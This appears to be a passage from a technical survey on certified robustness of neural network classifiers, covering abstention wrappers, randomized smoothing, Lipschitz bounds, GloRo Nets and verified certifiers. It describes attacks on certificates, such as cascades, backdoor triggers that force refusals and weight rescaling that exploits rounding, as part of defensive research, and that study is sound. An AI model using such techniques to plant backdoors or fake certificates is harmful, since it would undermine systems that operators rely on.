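Leino and colleagues point out that r = ε/2 is enough for global robustness with abstention at radius ε. Suppose the wrapper accepts two inputs x and x′ that are at most ε apart. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 is at most ε/2 from each. The certificates at x and x′ prove that F(m) = F(x) and F(m) = F(x′), respectively, so F(x) = F(x′). If the wrapper refuses either input, the property holds because ⊥ is compatible with every label.

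The wrapper therefore enforces a 2-safety property while checking one input at a time. It doesn't need to search for conflicting pairs, because at least one input in any such pair fails its own check. The proof holds for every network, even a very inaccurate one. It also allows an incomplete certifier, which only causes more refusals. But the certifier has to be sound on every input the system might receive, not just on test images.

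Certified accuracy is therefore also the share of clean test inputs for which the wrapper returns the right label. For example, a wrapper around the AD-CERT network from earlier, with an ℓ∞ radius of r = 2/255, would answer 65.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It would refuse at least 14.1%, the images that the network labels correctly but the certifier can't certify. The network misclassifies the other 20.8%, and the wrapper returns those wrong labels whenever they are stable.

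The midpoint proof also assumes that the midpoint is an input the certificates cover. Suppose all inputs are whole numbers, ε = 1 and r = 0.5. A ball of radius 0.5 around a whole number contains no other whole number, so a certifier that checks only whole numbers accepts every input, and the neighbours 0 and 1 can have different labels. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* states the theorem for any way of measuring distance, but its proof assumes that a midpoint exists.

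For images, the usual solution is to certify over real numbers. The network can label an image with a pixel brightness halfway between two adjacent 8-bit levels, even though no 8-bit file can store that value. For whole numbers, rounding r up also works, so r = 1 is enough for ε = 1 and r = 2 for ε = 3. Setting r = ε avoids the problem, since the ball around x then contains x′.

### Half the radius or all of it

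A wrapper with r = ε also provides the stronger guarantee from the previous section. If an attacker moved the original input by at most ε and the wrapper accepts the result, the network would have given the original the same label. With r = ε/2, this is guaranteed only if the wrapper would also have accepted the original.

Suppose a classifier returns the sign of a number x, counting zero as positive, and ε = 1. With r = 0.5, the wrapper returns "positive" for x ≥ 0.5 and "negative" for x < −0.5, and gives no answer in between. Accepted inputs with different labels are therefore more than 1 apart, as global robustness requires.

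Now suppose the wrapper receives 0.6. It answers "positive", because every number from 0.1 to 1.1 is positive. But an attacker may have produced the 0.6 by adding 1 to −0.4, which the classifier labels "negative". The wrapper would have refused −0.4, and global robustness permits an attacker to turn a refusal into an answer, even one that contradicts the classifier's label for the original input.

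With r = 1, the wrapper accepts only inputs that are at least 1 or below −1, so it refuses 0.6. Any original within 1 of an accepted positive input is at least 0, so it has the same label. The refusal region is now twice as wide, from −1 to 1 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5.

The better choice depends on what happens to refused inputs. Suppose a face recognition system opens a door for recognized employees and sends everyone else to a guard. If r = ε/2, a small perturbation might open the door for someone who would otherwise be sent to the guard, so the owner should use r = ε. The smaller radius makes sense if the only harm comes from conflicting accepted answers, as in a photo archive that should not file near-identical pictures under different labels.

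### Why a second network can't fill the gaps

A cascade runs several certified networks in a fixed order and returns the first label that comes with a certificate, so a later network may certify an input that an earlier one could not. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificates can be false even if every network in it has a sound certifier.

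The sign classifier with r = 1 shows how this happens when a cascade adds a second network that answers "positive" only for inputs of at least 3. At x = 1, the first network certifies "positive". At x = 0.9, it can't certify its label because the ball reaches down to −0.1. The cascade therefore uses the second network, which certifies "negative" because every number from −0.1 to 1.9 is below 3. Two inputs 0.1 apart get opposite labels. Each certificate is valid for its own network, but the midpoint proof works only if both certificates are for the same network.

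Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this and tried it on existing cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and supposedly certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of 11% under attack. In almost every experiment, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network, so the extra networks made the system less robust.

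Using several certifiers on one network is safe, because all their proofs are about the same function. Mangal and colleagues also prove that a weighted vote among certified networks can have a sound certificate. They haven't developed a training method for such a vote, and they expect its success to depend on the networks being neither too similar nor too different.

### Randomized smoothing

The wrapper needs a certificate while the user is waiting, and many of the certifiers described earlier are too slow for that. One solution, covered in the next section, is to build a network whose certificates are quick to compute. Another is randomized smoothing, which works with a network of any size or design because it only has to run the network.

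The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who improved on weaker guarantees from two earlier papers. They start from an ordinary network f and define a smoothed classifier g. The label g(x) is the one that f returns most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

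1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the true probability of the candidate label, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is greater than 1/2, return the candidate label and the certified ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

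The second step uses new copies because the label with the most votes in the first step may have come out ahead by chance. To use the procedure in the wrapper, the system must also refuse to answer whenever R is less than r.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label. The lower bound p is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is about 0.57. If the system used only 1,000 copies and 990 got the label, the share would be the same, but p would be lower and the radius would be about 0.49.

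The formula for R comes from a worst case. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If all we know is that f gives the candidate label to at least a share p of the original cloud, the most harmful possibility is a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. The candidate's share then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius.

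More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the smoothed classifier had 67% accuracy without perturbations. At radius 3, they needed σ = 1 and certified 12% of images, and accuracy without perturbations fell to 44%. The network also has to be trained on noisy images. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean ones, so smoothing is less useful as an addition to an existing system.

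The certificate applies to g, so the wrapper has to return g's label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports a test that used smoothing certificates to decide whether to trust the label of the unsmoothed network f. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, this caught only 53% of the successful attacks, probably because many attacks changed f's label but not g's.

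Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. Newer hardware is faster, but certification still needs the same number of runs.

### How failures add up

At 99.9% confidence, each call to the procedure returns a false certificate with probability at most α = 0.001. If the wrapper accepts two neighbours with different labels, at least one of their certificates must be false, so for two given neighbours this happens with probability at most 2α.

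Over many queries, the risk grows. If each of 1,000 independent queries has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker can exploit this by submitting the same bad input repeatedly, with new noise each time, until it gets a certificate. The 0.1% limits the chance that a query returns a false certificate, not the share of certificates that are false. If someone submits only inputs that don't deserve a certificate, every certificate they get is false.

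Lowering the failure rate only slightly reduces the largest radius the system can certify. To keep the total risk over a million queries below 0.1%, the system can set α to one in a billion. With 100,000 copies, that radius then falls from about 3.8σ to about 3.5σ. The operator has to decide in advance how many queries the guarantee should cover, and no finite number of samples reduces the risk to zero.

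### Close votes and missing certificates

Smoothing can lead to a refusal either because the vote is too close to show which label g would return, or because the label is clear but the certified radius is too small.

Cohen and colleagues also give a faster procedure that finds g's label without computing a radius. It takes a vote over noisy copies of the image and abstains if the top label's lead could easily be due to chance. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds.

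Suppose f gives the top label to exactly 54% of all possible noisy copies of an image, and σ = 0.25. A vote of 54 to 46 is too close to identify the top label confidently, but more samples fix this, since a vote of 5,400 to 4,600 is clear. The radius, however, would be only 0.025 even if the 54% were known exactly, so a wrapper with r = 0.1 has to refuse this image however many samples it takes.

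For the same reason, the sampling procedure can't replace the wrapper, even though it takes less computation. With enough samples, it answers almost everywhere, including on both sides of g's decision boundary, so two neighbouring inputs can get different labels. Global robustness requires refusing to answer in a strip along the boundary, and that strip must not shrink as the computation grows.

### Refusals on clean inputs

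The wrapper also refuses inputs that nobody has attacked. The October 2026 study *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2 perturbations. Its main certified test uses SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant of 1. The detector refuses an input if its margin is less than √2 × ε, because with that constant a perturbation of size ε can't change the margin by more than √2 × ε. The detector is therefore a wrapper with r = ε.

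The table shows the percentage of clean inputs refused. The last column is for VGG16, an ordinary network with no useful Lipschitz bound, so the detector estimates a local bound from a few nearby points.

| ℓ2 radius ε | SortNet, margin rule | SortNet, its own certified radius | VGG16, estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% | 93.6% |
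| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The second SortNet column is much higher than the first at most radii, and the study doesn't explain why. The two should match, because SortNet's certified radius should be its margin divided by √2, so refusing when this radius is below ε should be the same rule as refusing when the margin is below √2 × ε. The factor √2 may also be too small. It is correct if the vector of scores never moves further than the input in the ℓ2 norm, but SortNet's original design limits each score separately, in the ℓ∞ norm. Two scores could then move by ε in opposite directions, which would require a factor of 2 and more refusals. It seems safest to treat 10.5% and 31.5% as optimistic.

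The two SortNet rules and the VGG16 detector caught every successful attack in the tests. However, the VGG16 detector's estimated bound can be too low, and at ε = 0.1 only 75% of the successful attacks were both refused and covered by a proof. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training cut the refusals on clean inputs from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

These rates are for the stronger guarantee about the original input. If the owner only needs accepted neighbours to get the same label, certifying at half the radius is enough, so the 10.5% refusal rate would cover ε = 0.2. The network would also have mislabelled some of the refused images, so not every refusal is a loss.

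A better rule for refusing can reduce the drawbacks of refusal only so far. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves this by turning any system that can refuse into a classifier that always answers. Suppose that for some clean input x, the system labels x correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every input within ε of it. An attacker then moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the new classifier returns its label. Otherwise, it searches for any accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the label is correct.

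The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that the best possible accuracy with refusals at radius ε is no higher than the best possible robust accuracy without refusals at ε/2. With unlimited computation, the wrapper with r = ε/2 achieves this limit. The result can also be used to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors without certificates, the reported performance would have implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Later attacks broke many of these detectors.

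A network can also refuse fewer inputs if its robustness guarantee is weaker. Leino and Fredrikson relaxed the definitions of robustness to let related classes border each other, and found that this lowered refusal rates on satellite images and on photographs with many similar classes. In one of their artificial examples, the classes overlap, so a fully robust network has to refuse some realistic inputs. A network that may answer with two labels could handle all of them.

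### Attacks that force a refusal

A refused input has to go somewhere, and an attacker may want to send it there. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give two formulas for the damage. If a is the share of inputs that the wrapper refuses, then:

average usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback

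average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and a simpler backup program, which handles refused inputs, is right 80% of the time. The system is then right 96.2% of the time at a refusal rate of 10%, but only 81.8% of the time at a refusal rate of 90%. If a person handles the refused inputs instead, the same increase in the refusal rate creates nine times as much work. As with cascades, a backup program's answers can also conflict with the wrapper's certified ones.

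Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertified results to human reviewers. An attacker who can make many harmless apps fail certification could overwhelm the reviewers and hold up every update. In a self-driving car, a sticker on a traffic sign could make certification fail and force the driver to take over.

The attacks plant a backdoor during training. In the simpler version, the attacker adds a few images with a small white square in one corner and gives them random labels. The network can't learn a consistent label for images with the square, so its margins on those images are small and the certifier fails. Images without the square are almost unaffected, which makes the attack hard to notice in testing.

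In one experiment with handwritten digits and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, adding 1% of such images reduced the certified share of images with the square from 88.3% to 3.5%. The main results give 15.6% for what appears to be the same setting, so the size of the effect varies. A supplier who controls the whole training process can do more damage. At radius 0.05, such an attack lowered the certified share by 95 percentage points, to zero, while the network still labelled 98.6% of the images with the square correctly.

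Certified training gave some protection at larger radii. At radius 0.05, 93.6% of the images with the square were still certified after the 1% attack, but the networks trained this way had an average accuracy of only 8.8% on such images. The wrapper would have returned wrong answers with valid certificates instead of refusing.

Existing defences against backdoors did not help much. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer, starting with the least active, raised the certified share from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for images without the square. Two detection methods found nothing, probably because they look for backdoors that push inputs towards a particular label.

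Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle the system's full load, not just the share of inputs refused in testing. Such a fallback is safe but expensive, and it removes much of the reason for using a network. They also call for proven limits on how often an attacker can force a refusal.

Such a limit is available for small perturbations of the input. Suppose F gives the same label everywhere in the ball of radius ε + r around a clean input. After any perturbation of size up to ε, the ball of radius r around the new input still lies inside that larger ball, so a complete certifier will still accept the new input. A certifier based on a fixed Lipschitz bound will also accept it if it could certify the clean input at radius ε + r, because its certified radius shrinks by at most the size of the perturbation.

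For example, a wrapper around the LipNeXt network from earlier, with an ℓ2 radius of r = 36/255, answers 81.7% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. An attacker limited to perturbations of 36/255 can make the wrapper refuse some of these, but it still answers at least 68.6% of all test images correctly, which is the network's certified accuracy at 72/255.

Smoothing works much the same way. Cohen and colleagues warn that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and force an abstention, and they suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the vote stays clear. Neither limit applies to the backdoor, because a white square changes the image by much more than the radius allows. To guard against that attack, the operator has to know where the training data and the network came from.

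## Bounding a network's sensitivity over the whole input space

Randomized smoothing takes thousands of runs to certify one input. One run is enough if we already know how fast the network's scores can change. Let f(x) be the vector of scores at x. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most L if:

For all x and all x′: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Like global robustness, this is a claim about every pair of inputs, and two runs are enough to refute it. But useful classifiers can satisfy it. The temperature network, for example, has L = 1 although its label changes at 70 degrees. Brau and colleagues point out that the label itself can't have a Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the boundary.

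Engineers can compute an upper bound on L from the network's weights alone, without searching for pairs of inputs. They can do this once, before deployment, and the bound then applies to every input the system receives.

### From the margin to a radius

Suppose a perturbation of ℓ2 size r changes the top score by a and a rival's score by b. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the whole vector of changes, so √(a² + b²) ≤ Lr. The margin shrinks by b − a. For a given length, this is largest when the top score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount, which is at most Lr/√2. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r, and the label can't change under any perturbation smaller than

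R = margin / (√2·L).

If the top two scores are 3.2 and 1.7 and L = 1, the margin is 1.5 and the radius is about 1.06. If we knew only that each score changes by at most r, the top score could fall by r while the other rose by r, and the radius would be only 0.75. The bound on the whole vector excludes this case, because two changes of size r would give a change vector of length 1.41r, which exceeds r. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for every ℓp norm. In the ℓ∞ norm the divisor is 2L.

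The formula also implies the margin-based version of global robustness. If any input's margin is greater than √2·L·ε, the network assigns the same label throughout the ball of radius ε around that input. By the midpoint proof, a system that refuses every input whose certified radius is ε/2 or less is globally robust with abstention.

A small L does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Dividing all scores by ten divides both L and the margin by ten, so the radius stays the same. This makes the certificate harder to manipulate than a confidence threshold.

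Randomized smoothing fits the same formula. If p is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original network. With two classes, the transformed scores are Φ⁻¹(p) and −Φ⁻¹(p), so their margin is 2Φ⁻¹(p) and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) from the previous section.

Massena and colleagues extend the certificate to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Changing several labels requires changing the score vector of each pixel involved, and the squares of these changes add up. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change the labels of a group of pixels only if the squares of their certified radii add up to at most ε². If every pixel has a certified radius of 0.1, a perturbation of size 1 can change at most 100 labels. For street scenes of 1024 by 1024 pixels,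 computing the certificates took less than 0.1 seconds, and the method was about 600 times faster than smoothing.

### Computing a bound from the weights

The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies ReLU. The constants cancel when we compare two inputs, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

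In the toy network for cats, dogs and foxes, the first layer has rows (10, −10) and (5, 5) and a spectral norm of 14.14. The output layer has a norm of 1.41, so L is at most the product of the two norms, which is 20. At the input (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/(√2 × 20), or about 0.035, while the nearest tie is 0.063 away.

Leino and colleagues get a larger radius by bounding the difference between two scores directly. The cat score minus the dog score is h₁ − h₂, which changes by at most √2 times the change in the vector (h₁, h₂). The constant for this difference is therefore at most 14.14 × 1.41 = 20. This bound needs no further factor of √2 because it already accounts for both scores changing, so the radius is 1/20 = 0.05.

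The result is still below 0.063 because the product combines the worst cases of the two layers, which don't coincide. The first layer stretches a perturbation most when the perturbation changes only h₁, while h₁ − h₂ is most sensitive to opposite changes in h₁ and h₂.

In deeper networks this slack multiplies from layer to layer. For an ordinary MNIST network with seven layers, Leino and colleagues computed a bound of 54,000 on how fast the margin could change. A margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of about 0.0002. Their search for the steepest pair of inputs found a rate of only 140, so the bound may be hundreds of times too high. But even with a constant of 140, the same margin would give a radius of about 0.07. Ordinary training doesn't limit how quickly the scores change, so a tighter bound can't solve the whole problem.

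### GloRo Nets

Leino and colleagues dealt with this by including the bound in training. Their GloRo Nets (short for "globally robust") have an extra score for ⊥. If j is the class with the highest score, the extra score is:

f⊥(x) = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + Kᵢⱼ·ε over all other classes i,

where Kᵢⱼ bounds how fast the difference between the scores of i and j can change. If f⊥(x) is at least as high as the top score, the network returns ⊥. With scores of 3.2 and 1.7 and K = √2, the extra score is 3.11 for ε = 1, so the network answers. For ε = 1.1 it is 3.26, so the network refuses. This puts the wrapper from the previous section inside the network, with the certifier reduced to a single extra output.

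Every training image is labeled with its true class, never ⊥, so standard training penalizes a refusal like any other mistake. Since the bounds Kᵢⱼ depend on the network's weights, training can avoid refusals either by increasing the margins or by reducing the norms of the layers. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant that weights accuracy and robustness separately.

In 2021, a GloRo Net reached 62.8% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, compared with 47.9% for a leading earlier method that used local bounds. Its clean accuracy was 97.0%. The bound on the margin's rate of change was 2.3, compared with 54,000 for the ordinary network. A search found pairs of inputs with a rate of 1.9, so the bound was nearly tight. The bound was looser on CIFAR-10, where Leino and colleagues estimated that replacing it with the highest rate they found would raise certified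 accuracy from 58% to 64%. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

### Local bounds and global bounds

A local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate of change within the ball around one input. It is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller. Suppose a temperature network computes a single score, with positive values meaning "hot". The score is −1 up to 69.9 degrees, rises linearly to 1 at 70.1 and stays there. Its slope is 10 between those temperatures and 0 elsewhere. With a radius of 2 degrees, local bounds certify the readings 60 and 80. The global bound allows the score to change by as much as 20 within that radius, so it certifies no reading.

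But the score (x − 70)/2 gives both readings the same labels and has a slope of 1/2 everywhere. At 60 and 80 its size is 5, and it can change by only 1 within the radius, so the global bound now certifies both. Leino and colleagues prove that such a replacement exists for any finite set of inputs that local bounds can certify. For two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. By the midpoint argument, inputs in the set with different labels are more than 2ε apart.
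2. Give every other point in the space the label of the nearest input in the set. The boundary between the two labels then lies halfway between inputs, so each input in the set is more than ε from it.
3. Define the new score as the distance to this boundary divided by ε, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. A distance can't change faster than the point moves, so the score's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε.
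4. At each input in the set, the score is more than 1 away from zero. Within radius ε it can change by at most 1, so the label is certified.

Networks can at least approximate such scores. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some architectures with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant.

Leino and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network. It also doesn't ensure accuracy on new images, because the construction uses all the inputs in advance and labels everything else by its nearest neighbour. Even if training found the right function, the product of the layers' norms might be far above the true constant. In the MNIST experiment, the average local rate that a search could find was 0.8, well below the global bound of 2.3. The two would be equal in the theorem's construction.

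### Layers with a constant of 1

Most later networks fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and training only has to increase the margins. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm is a simple way to bound the layers. This makes the matrix's largest stretch equal to 1, but differences in other directions can still shrink. If each of ten layers halves a difference, it shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, which can leave very small margins.

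Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of vectors. According to Hu and colleagues, they are fundamental to networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 because they make tight bounds possible.

Training can push weights toward orthogonality by adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only if W is orthogonal. But training has to balance this penalty against accuracy, so the weights usually end up only close to orthogonal. A stricter method trains a matrix θ without constraints and uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the weights, which is always orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix, this exponential is a rotation, and training chooses the angle. LipNeXt instead uses an optimizer that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, so the weights are orthogonal after every step.

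Convolutional layers are harder to constrain because they apply a small set of weights across an image, and the bound has to cover the whole operation. *Orthogonium* (2026) provides a library of orthogonal layers, including convolutional ones, with unit tests.

The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. With ReLU, a network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two weight matrices each have a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x. The MinMax activation takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|. Each step has a constant of 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exact. In the GloRo experiment on MNIST at radius 1.58, replacing ReLU with MinMax raised certified accuracy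 from 51.9% to 62.8%.

### Why standard attention has no bound

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, don't have a Lipschitz constant over an unlimited range of inputs. To see why, suppose the input consists of two tokens, the single numbers a and b, and all the layer's weights are 1. The output for the first token is then an average of a and b, weighted by the softmax of a² and ab.

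At a = 0, both weights are 1/2 and the output is b/2. Increasing a slightly also changes the weights, so the output changes at a rate of 1/2 + b²/4. That rate is 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every b. Limiting the inputs to a fixed range would ensure a finite constant, but in this example that constant would grow with the square of the range.

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space because it multiplies inputs by each other. Softmax isn't the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives a bound of 1/2 for it in every ℓp norm. Replacing the product with a squared distance between tokens gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

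### Norms that come out too low

A Lipschitz certificate is sound only if the computed bound is at least the true constant. Leino and colleagues compute spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by WᵀW. This turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which W stretches the final vector. Since W can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early therefore gives a certified radius that is too large.

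Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, whose spectral norm is the square of the original, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. Taking n further square roots gives an upper bound on ‖W‖. For the first layer of the toy network, whose true norm is 14.142, the two methods give:

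| Steps | Power method, starting from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.18 | 15.81 |
| 1 | 13.83 | 14.36 |
| 2 | 14.12 | 14.15 |

If the power method started from (1, 1), it would return 7.07 at every step, because that vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch. The certificates would then be twice as large as they should be. A random starting vector makes this very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

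Leino and colleagues run the power method until it converges before certifying, so this error should normally be tiny. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found more serious problems in Leino and colleagues' code: three flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector at each step to avoid dividing by zero. This made the computed norm too low for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which doesn't meaningfully change the network's outputs or its true Lipschitz constant. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

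The code also certified an input at every radius if all its scores were equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. Finally, when weights were extremely small, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the code certified everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies a vector of scores at radius ε, the network is locally robust with that radius at every input that produces those scores. The proof covers the computation of the Lipschitz bounds and the comparison with the margin. The program uses Gram iteration, rounds square roots up, and computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

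The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, such as that the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. It applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without added constants, and it assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers. Tobler and colleagues tested the certifier on three networks trained with the GloRo method:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
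|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Once the bounds are available, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds. On the same networks, the verified code's certified accuracies are only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points below those reported by the original GloRo code. The low CIFAR-10 score is due more to the network than to the verified code, since the network's clean accuracy is about 30 points below that of the most advanced GloRo-style networks.

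### Rounding in the deployed network

Certificates that assume exact arithmetic can be false. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside certified radii, where rounding can change the label. They found them for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, and for up to 15% of inputs to an MNIST network certified by bound propagation. These rates also depend on measuring the perturbation in floating-point arithmetic. The attack still succeeded, though less often, when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the perturbation's size instead.

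Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a sound remedy, because the rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues found cases where the attack still worked after they subtracted 0.1. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the error could be.

Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate the true radius, and this slack may be enough to absorb the rounding. Toby Murray, who co-wrote the Dafny certifier, tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For all three networks, a search found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii in the table above, it found none for unmodified test images.

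An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so the network loses the finer detail in those units. The modified network had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the radius that got a different label. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

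A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding may change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's solution is to require a larger margin:

margin > K·ε + (rounding error at x) + (rounding error anywhere within ε of x),

where K bounds the margin's rate of change, and the two error terms are worst-case bounds computed from the weights and the size of the input. This check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. Certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are much larger relative to the radius. Measuring the network's behaviour in double precision before deployment gives tighter error bounds, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

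Murray also cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in floating point and adding a bound on its rounding error. The Rocq proof assistant checked the mathematics, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

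## Checking all pairs with two copies of the network

A Lipschitz bound computed from the weights covers every pair of inputs, but it is usually far too high to be useful unless training kept it low. For an existing network, a verifier can instead check directly whether any two nearby inputs get conflicting labels. Self-composition reduces this check to a property of single runs, as it did for the payroll program.

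### One question about a joined network

The joined network consists of two copies with the same weights. The verifier receives a list of conditions that describe a violation and looks for a pair of inputs that meets all of them. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds.

Take the toy network that sorts two-pixel images, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, and the margin-based definition of global robustness. To find out whether a small change can turn a cat with a margin of at least m into a dog, we would give the verifier these conditions:

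```
domain     x₁, x₂, x₁′ and x₂′ are between 0 and 1
link       |x₁ − x₁′| ≤ 0.05 and |x₂ − x₂′| ≤ 0.05
copy 1     h₁  = ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂),    h₂  = ReLU(5x₁ + 5x₂ − 4)
copy 2     h₁′ = ReLU(10x₁′ − 10x₂′),  h₂′ = ReLU(5x₁′ + 5x₂′ − 4)
forbidden  h₁ − h₂ ≥ m and h₂′ ≥ h₁′
```

Without the link, the verifier could return any cat and any dog. With the link and m = 0.5, it could return (0.59, 0.41), which is a cat with a margin of 0.8, and (0.54, 0.46), which is a dog. For m = 1.1 there is no such pair, because a change of 0.05 per pixel can't reduce the cat score minus the dog score by more than 1 anywhere in the domain.

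Everything in the list is linear except the ReLUs, which verifiers for local robustness already handle. The copies don't have to run one after the other, as they did in the payroll example. According to *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025), independent copies can be composed in other ways, and a good choice can simplify verification. Two copies of a network can run side by side, layer by layer, which lets a verifier compare each unit with the same unit in the other copy.

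### Why the search grows

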